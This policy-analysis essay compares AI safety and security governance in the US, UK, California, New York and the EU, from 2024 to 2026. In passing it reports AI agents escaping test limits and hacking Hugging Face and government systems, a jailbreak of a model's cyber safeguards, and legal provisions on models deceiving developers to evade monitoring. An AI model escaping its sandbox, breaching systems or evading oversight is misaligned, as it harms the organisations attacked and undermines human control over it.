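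The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs intelligence and cybersecurity agencies to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to help the government choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and tells prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

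The order rests on a claim about misuse, specifically in cyber-attacks. Trump also appeals to America's "global AI dominance". The order does not use the word "safety" or refer to biological weapons, discrimination or loss of control. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or one that hid its intentions from its developer, unless the model was also good at hacking.

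The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a break with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", though it also promises "the best and safest tech". Scientific American described the order as a fundamental shift away from Trump's own earlier hands-off policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead describes the order as broadly continuing an existing reliance on voluntary testing, with some tasks that resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. It does identify an apparent change of emphasis, from safety in the sense of aligning AI with human values to security against attack.

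Some of the older concerns, about reliability and human control, survived in a memorandum on AI for national security that Trump signed three days after the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". No such requirement applied to the public release of a model.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

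On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting the models anywhere in the world or giving any "foreign person" access to them, even inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody.

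Anthropic understood officials to have a different reason from the one they gave in writing. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

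Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) instead concerns a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyber-attacks. The company understood that officials had learned of one, and replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that no provider could make its safeguards perfect, and that a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

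Both reasons concern misuse, but they call for different remedies. A rule based on nationality was a poor remedy for weak safeguards, because a jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for an intelligence officer in Beijing. Had Anthropic been able to tell American users from foreign ones, every American user would have kept access. The rule made more sense as a way to prevent diversion to foreign armies, although it also cut off allies.

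The available law may explain the mismatch. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but Congress has given it no general power to recall a dangerous AI model. An official worried about a jailbreak would therefore have had to write a letter restricting foreigners' access. Just Security argued that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the department may be left with private, one-off directives that hide the real threat from the public. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

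The department relaxed the controls in two steps and kept to its written reason. On 26 June, after an assessment of "diversion risks", Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed a limited return of Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on standards and the models' release. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, again citing diversion risks, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

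### Did a safety story collide with a race story?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of scholars of internet policy, explains these events by arguing that two incompatible stories have driven AI policy. In one, AI might become an "autonomous, omnipotent life form" and destroy humanity, so the world must slow down and cooperate. In the other, the United States is in a race with China and must speed up. The group thinks the Trump administration tried to follow both in June and July 2026 and became incoherent. It calls Executive Order 14409 "schizophrenic" because the first section praises freedom from regulation, while the third invites the government to examine unreleased models. Ten days later, in the group's view, the Commerce Department did what the order had promised not to do.

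The official texts support only part of this. The order adopts methods that people worried about catastrophe had promoted for years, including capability thresholds and testing before release, but it does not adopt their reasons. Neither the order nor the published grounds for the export controls refers to AI acting on its own. A government that cared only about beating China could want everything in both measures, since it would want to repair its own computers before a powerful hacking tool became widely available and to keep that tool away from Chinese intelligence.

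The Commerce Department also did not strictly break the order's promise. Trump had written that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing, and Lutnick relied on export law rather than that section. But the group is right about the practical effect, since an American company had to withdraw a product from American customers.

The group's account of the safety story itself conflates fear of extinction, talk of "catastrophic risks", and the general demand for guardrails, and describes the result in terms few of the story's supporters would accept. Someone can want models tested for whether they help with cyber-attacks without believing in an omnipotent machine. The group prefers a third story, in which AI is one more part of a global digital economy subject to market forces, and its dismissive description of the safety story makes this third one look like the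 only sober choice.

The Internet Governance Project's reading fits the letter "Pacing the Frontier" better. The letter, which 1,324 employees of AI companies signed in late July, warned of a "real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked governments to build on existing work to monitor new models. The Internet Governance Project takes that existing work to be Executive Order 14409. If that is correct, the signatories warned about losing control of AI but asked governments to build on a scheme designed to detect hacking skill. The two concerns overlap, but a test of hacking skill doesn't measure whether a model tries to escape.

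### Human control and the Manchester Compact

In Britain the word "control" had also acquired a second meaning. In April 2026 the technology department (DSIT) published *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, which was about the country's power over a technology that foreign companies dominate, rather than whether humans could control the systems.

That summer's incidents brought back the language of safety. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the government from the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked what the incident meant for Britain's "AI safety framework" and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, at first kept to the language of security. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI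 "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that he faced questions in Parliament just after Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction, and replied that AI "poses risks to our national security".

By November, both words were in use together. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has "AI safety and security" in its subtitle, and cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models as a gap in British policy, and discusses a power to stop dangerous models.

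On 29 November the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, sent Burnham a letter that was mostly about safety. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's leaders as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also described how far companies already use AI to build AI. OpenAI, for example, had valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

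Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham concluded that humans had to remain in control. He proposed four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
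2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the planned agreement as one on "AI safety", so the word "safety" returned to official use along with the claim about loss of control. Burnham was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human direction. He did not mention extinction, and told the MPs that he did not want "to create a sense that all is doom". Bias remained absent after his predecessors' government had excluded it from the institute's work.

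Misuse was still part of the argument. Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and he cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. This is evidence that criminals have better tools, but it has little bearing on whether AI will escape human control, the subject of the institute's letter.

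The domestic measures Burnham announced were also mostly about cyber-attacks. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would raise fines for companies with lax security. To keep AI itself under control, he asked developers to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with testing, and promised to discuss new standards with other governments.

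## California's bills on catastrophic harm, 2024 and 2025

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so California's legislature wrote its own. In 2024 it passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against mass casualties and damage on a similar scale. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Some opponents of SB 1047 inaccurately dismissed it as a law against science fiction.

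### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model qualified if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it, at a cost of over $100 million. A version of such a model that somebody had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, also qualified if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the calculation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

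The central term was "critical harm", and it had four parts:

1. Somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
3. A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.
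4. Somebody or something causes other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

A covered model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The first part of the definition concerned misuse, as did most of the second. The third included loss of control but was wider, since a model can lack oversight simply because nobody is watching it. If an owner had left an agent unattended and it had stolen $500 million, the theft would have counted, whether or not the agent resisted being switched off. Discrimination and everyday errors fell outside the definition. Extinction would have met it, but so would a disaster that killed a tiny fraction of California's population. The bill depended on the phrase "mass casualties" but left a gap by not specifying how many deaths that meant.

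Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

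The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, loss of property or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the fines could reach $10 million and then $30 million.

### How it came to be called a bill about extinction

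Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener (2024) rejected this in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He complained that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" afraid of the Terminator. He wrote that such risks, whether or not they were real, "are not the focus of this legislation". He had in mind new pathogens, and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks, and called these harms catastrophic "though not necessarily existential".

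The bill's text supports Wiener on "existential", but Lofgren had a point about "hypothetical". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. According to the analysis, GPT-4 could possibly cause a critical harm but probably would not. Wiener's evidence, which included biosecurity experts' tests of recent models, was about where the technology was heading.

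Lofgren's complaint about neglected harms is an example of the distraction argument, and Wiener had a good answer. Congress often combines many proposals in one large bill, but California's legislature usually considers them one at a time. Its members had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session, and about 30 were still pending in August. Wiener listed nine, including bills on election deepfakes, faked sexual images and automated decisions. He added that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the others.

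But the bill's supporters had contributed to the confusion. The committee set out in its analysis to correct "misconception" about the bill, then praised it as a framework for dealing with a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase taken from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. It also quoted both 2023 open letters. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose name links it to the publisher of the extinction statement. The Los Angeles Times (2024) began an editorial in favour of the bill by citing the pause letter and its "digital minds". Someone who learned about SB 1047 from these sources could reasonably conclude that it was about extinction. Fortune (2024) described it more accurately, as a bill against the use of AI for things like cyberattacks and biological weapons.

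### Objections that missed the text

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticized the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), which other opponents later cited. Without ridiculing fears of extinction, she argued that developers could not predict every use of their models, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate the community that builds on open models, which anyone can download and alter.

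Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, checked Li's claims against the bill. He replied that it required reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms and did not require developers to predict every use. He added that the duty to shut a model down ended once the model left its developer's control. He also doubted that Li's term "little tech" fit a company able to spend $100 million on training a model. The final text supports him on the shutdown duty, which covers only models "controlled by a developer". The June draft was less clear because it applied those words to modified models and copies but not to the original.

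The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Lovely's *Lies and deception* calls this flatly untrue. The warning exaggerated a clause then in the bill that required company officers to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz, another investment firm, made the point more carefully in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). It accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but argued that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements, such as the size of a future harm. The final bill required only a signed statement and did not mention perjury.

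Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. According to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), she wanted California to protect consumers, data and intellectual property, and found the bill "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit". SB 1047 was not about data or intellectual property. According to Lovely, Pelosi cited Li and other members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its letter against the bill. Repeated citation of this kind could give a mistaken reading authority without anyone checking it again.

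### Objections that met the text

Li's objection about open models was stronger. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model would not cause critical harm, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted any developer could do. In the June draft, the developer remained responsible until somebody else had used 3 × 10^25 calculations to fine-tune the model, nearly a third of the minimum that brought an original model under the bill. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), but OpenAI said a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about 65 million times fewer. Someone else could therefore change a model at almost no cost, and the original developer would still be responsible for it.

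Legislators added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning in response to the open-source community's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). But they also put the minimum into the definition of a modified copy. Read literally, that definition included copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune and left out cheaper ones. The bill still required testing for the effects of later modifications.

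Yoshua Bengio supported the bill but acknowledged that it would burden developers of open models. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an article Wiener's office helped arrange, he wrote that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for much more advanced open models. He thought this was right because nobody can recall a model once it is public, and gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to produce child pornography. He and Li understood the bill's effect on open models in much the same way, but disagreed about whether the restriction was worth it.

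Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, also had some sound objections. It pointed out that the draft then before the legislature set no minimum cost for fine-tuning; the final bill added one. Its claim that start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training was weaker, since its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors. It also argued that the bill would add little because the law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. This directly addressed the bill's main claim, which was about misuse, but those laws punish attackers after an attack, while SB 1047 was meant to stop developers from supplying help with one.

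The committee found other faults in June. Developers could get an exemption by showing that a model was harmless, but they had to do so before training it, when there was nothing to test. A company could also avoid most of the rules by copying its model onto different hardware. The definition of harm might also have excluded a robot's stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The committee's amendments addressed all three faults.

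Bengio called what remained of the bill a "bare minimum". In a letter that Marcus quotes, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig complained that AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

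### The veto message

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto, one about the size of models and the other about how people use them. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". This was an objection to the bill's method, not its aim. It had some merit, because the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, and a cheap model able to design a pathogen would have stayed outside the law. Newsom did not explain why that was a reason to leave the expensive models unregulated too.

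He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom was judging a bill about catastrophic harm by a standard designed for present harms and unreliable systems. Whether a system makes critical decisions matters a great deal for discrimination in lending or hiring, and whether it uses sensitive data matters for privacy. Neither matters much for misuse, because a model deployed as an ordinary chatbot could help somebody make a nerve agent.

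The two reasons also pull in opposite directions, since the first makes the bill too narrow and the second makes it too broad.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, though he did not call the risks existential. But he repeatedly contrasted the bill with "real threats", "actual threats" and risks that were "specific, known". He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that these included two protecting performers from deepfakes of their likenesses. Such laws are useful, but they don't address biological weapons or attacks on the power grid.

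### SB 53 clause by clause

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li and two others to propose a better approach. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on its recommendations. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as enacted. The text of SB 53 is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
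|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took over 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Size of harm | "Mass casualties" or, except for weapons, $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident |
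| Weapons | A model causes or materially enables the harm | A model gives "expert-level assistance" |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure by a model or with its precise instructions | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Models acting alone | Conduct that would be a crime, with limited oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful oversight, or "evading the control" of the developer or user |
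| Other comparable harm | Included | Not included |
| Release | Test the model; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model; no ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

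SB 53 calls the danger "catastrophic risk" and, unlike SB 1047, sets a threshold for the number of victims. Its definition also covers fewer cases of misuse. If a criminal blacked out a city by following a model's instructions, the harm would have met SB 1047's definition, but it would not meet SB 53's unless the model acted without meaningful supervision.

However, the law Newsom signed deals more explicitly with loss of control than the bill he had vetoed. It names the evasion of control as a route to catastrophe, and requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide the state with summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

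The bill he signed in 2025 does not impose strict duties on developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the law sets no particular safety standard and requires developers only to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer must then follow its own published framework, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. The fines are much smaller than those in SB 1047, but they can apply before anyone is hurt, for example when a company fails to publish a required report. Most fines under SB 1047 would have required actual harm or an imminent threat.

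Late amendments weakened SB 53 by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping whistleblower protections for contractors. Another change strengthened it by lowering the threshold for catastrophic harm to 50 people, from 100 in an earlier draft described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both bills also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

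### Who changed position

Anthropic had cautiously supported the 2024 bill, and it fully supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the committee's analysis, it praised the new bill for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the requirements would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little, while preventing rivals from saving money by doing less.

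The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet had opposed SB 1047, but by September 2025 they opposed SB 53 only "unless amended". In their letter, they complained that the bill exempted small companies that might build dangerous models, giving the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, and they did not dismiss catastrophe as science fiction. Wiener's bill used a threshold based on company size even though Newsom's experts had given the same warning about such thresholds.

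Li fought SB 1047 and then helped lead the group whose report shaped its successor, SB 53. Her change is harder to describe, because the report recommended principles and did not endorse a bill. SB 53's listed supporters were groups with very different fears, including the Service Employees International Union in California, the girls' rights group Rights4Girls and the Existential Risk Observatory.

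### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. It defined the risks much as SB 53 did but was stricter on reporting and penalties. Developers had to report incidents within 72 hours, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. It was more lenient in one respect, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

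Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. The final terms kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and set January 2027 as the starting date. As in California, the focus on catastrophic harm remained but the penalties were reduced. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, though it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

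### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, and the biggest difference between the bills was that the second required less of companies. This is the best evidence that the burden on companies influenced him more than the caricature of SB 1047's supporters as people afraid of science fiction. The caricature would have given him the same reason to reject SB 53, because the legislature's analysis of that bill also discussed models that deceive their operators and cited the extinction statement. The evidence is not conclusive, since a year of progress in AI and a report from his own experts may also have changed his mind.

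His public remarks were consistent with this. Shortly before the veto, he told a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", as quoted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Early in the veto message, he notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

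Pressure from those companies and their allies probably contributed to Newsom's veto. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. It passed the final version in August by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Legislators had softened the bill between the two votes, so its text is unlikely to explain the added opposition. This evidence doesn't show what Newsom heard in private or whether lobbying changed his view.

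Drafting faults in SB 1047 explain less of Newsom's veto. Legislators had fixed the worst of them by August 2024, and the only one Newsom raised was the threshold. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations and added a revenue test, which does little to address his concern about small, dangerous models.

Caricatures of the bill may still have had an indirect effect. Claims about jail and kill switches alarmed software developers, and Pelosi's opposition made it easier for Newsom, a Democrat, to veto a bill that his own party had passed. Lofgren's contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks also resembles Newsom's contrast between the bill and "real threats". But he could have drawn that contrast without her, and he had enough other reasons to veto the bill.

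## Systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two separate schemes for dealing with risk. One sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and addresses what legislators called "systemic risk". In principle, this gives people who fear discrimination and people who fear a loss of control their own rules, but in 2025 a dispute broke out over which risks counted as systemic.

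### Rules for uses, then rules for models

The European Commission proposed the first version of the Act in 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from a Brussels think tank, lists the Act's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, and puts most of its duties on high-risk ones. Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that legislators listed high-risk cases but never defined "high risk" in general. The cases include AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product and AI in sensitive fields such as health care or the courts. These rules mostly address unreliable systems and present harms.

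The scheme works only if someone can tell what a system is for. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating, and it had no single purpose. The same model could write a birthday poem, rank job applicants or answer questions about viruses.

The Future of Life Institute had been asking the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems, because rules for individual uses could miss faults in the underlying model. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute made a similar demand in a policy brief. Timnit Gebru supported the brief, two weeks after she and her co-authors had criticized the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. She and AI Now wanted developers to answer for bias and other harms that they build into a model before anyone adapts it. The Future of Life Institute also worried about losing control of later models. Both concerns led to the same rule, since the company that trains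 a model knows most about it and is often the only one able to fix it.

Developers wanted most of the duties to fall on businesses that used a model for risky purposes. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy also proposed regulating uses and leaving the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. This argument was more about industry than about which risks were real. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American companies, and their governments didn't want to burden them.

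The negotiators compromised that December. All developers of general-purpose models have some duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### What legislators meant by "systemic"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a failure in one bank or market will bring down the rest. The AI Act defines it differently. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread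 widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

Extinction would fit this definition, though legislators did not name it. Widespread discrimination might fit it too. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a developer must presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Carey objects that a smaller model could be dangerous if someone built it into critical infrastructure, and that a larger one might pose no systemic risk. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047. The EU handles this problem better than California's bill did, because the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its autonomy and how many businesses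 use it. In spring 2025 the rules covered only about 25 models, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

### How discrimination left the list

Legislators left the details to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply in some other way. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part.

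The first draft, of November 2024, listed six systemic risks, which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarises as cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into "loss of human oversight" and added a second list of risks that companies only had to consider. The table shows the later changes.

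| Version | Every signatory must assess | Left largely to the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of human oversight, large-scale illegal discrimination | Privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, system failures and others |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and others |
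| Final Code, July 2025 | Cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | The same harms, plus mental health, the environment, concentration of power and others, through a compulsory process |

The first three compulsory risks in the final Code mainly concern misuse, and the fourth is loss of control. Most of the present harms are in the right-hand column. The Code places unreliability elsewhere, listing errors and invented answers among the possible sources of a systemic risk.

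Some groups had disliked the compulsory list even when it included discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the drafters to weigh the probability of theoretical catastrophes more explicitly and to broaden the entry on discrimination (CDT 2024). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on the same draft warned that effort spent on its less well-evidenced categories would leave better-evidenced risks short of resources. The distraction argument is most plausible when applied to a compliance budget in this way, because a company has only so many people to run tests. However, the evidence has changed since then, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face itself in July 2026.

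### The protest of March 2025

In the third draft, the drafters gave two reasons for moving discrimination. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), one was that the rest of the Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, could deal with these risks better. The other was the legal definition. If a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, a harm that older and weaker models already cause doesn't qualify.

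CDT's reply to the first reason is strong. The Act's detailed duties on fundamental rights apply to finished systems in listed fields, and a product built on one of the most capable models may fall outside those fields. Only public authorities and some private companies must carry out a full assessment of a system's effect on rights. The EU's main law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A biased model could therefore end up in thousands of products whose makers had no duty to look for the bias and little information to help them find it.

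On the second reason, both sides could appeal to the text. The drafters' reading gives effect to the words "specific to", which their critics' reading makes nearly redundant. But legislators also put fundamental rights in the definition, and presumably expected some risks to those rights to count. The drafters could answer that manipulation, which also threatens rights, had stayed on the list. CDT also offered evidence that discrimination can grow with capability. Researchers had found that larger language models were better at processing African American English than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against it.

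Several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in protest. In the letter, which Fortune (2025) published in full, they accused the drafters of confusing the question of which models the law covers with that of which risks their developers must then assess. In their view, high-impact capabilities mattered only for deciding which models were covered. One signatory, the Dutch member of the European Parliament Kim van Sparrentak, wrote that fundamental rights and democracy "are not voluntary", as quoted in DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

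According to DutchNews, the newspaper de Volkskrant took the change to mean that companies would no longer have to test their models for racist or discriminatory content, which slightly overstated it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) stated that leaving something out of the Code did not release a company from its duty to assess systemic risks under the Act. But a company that thought discrimination was not a systemic risk would have had no reason to test for it, and nobody else was likely to correct the omission, because outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had selected.

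Campaign groups sent their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Its signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the free speech group ARTICLE 19 and the European Writers' Council. Pour Demain and The Future Society, two think tanks that work on severe risks from advanced AI, also signed. They could do so without weakening their own cause, since the letter asked the Commission to add risks to the compulsory list and not to remove any. CDT signed too, three months after questioning how much weight the drafters gave to catastrophe. Hugging Face did not sign, and in its comments on the third draft it continued to object to the selected risks. The groups mainly disagreed about how much effort each risk deserved, which they didn't have to settle in order to sign the letter.

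### Why the drafters shortened the list

There is no evidence that the drafters gave up discrimination to keep loss of control on the compulsory list. The change does look like the trade one would expect from the distraction argument, since a present harm became optional while loss of control stayed compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, was one of the chairs, but he led the group on technical safeguards, while Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment. Bengio's presence is also weak evidence about the change, because he was already a chair during the first two drafts, when discrimination was on the list.

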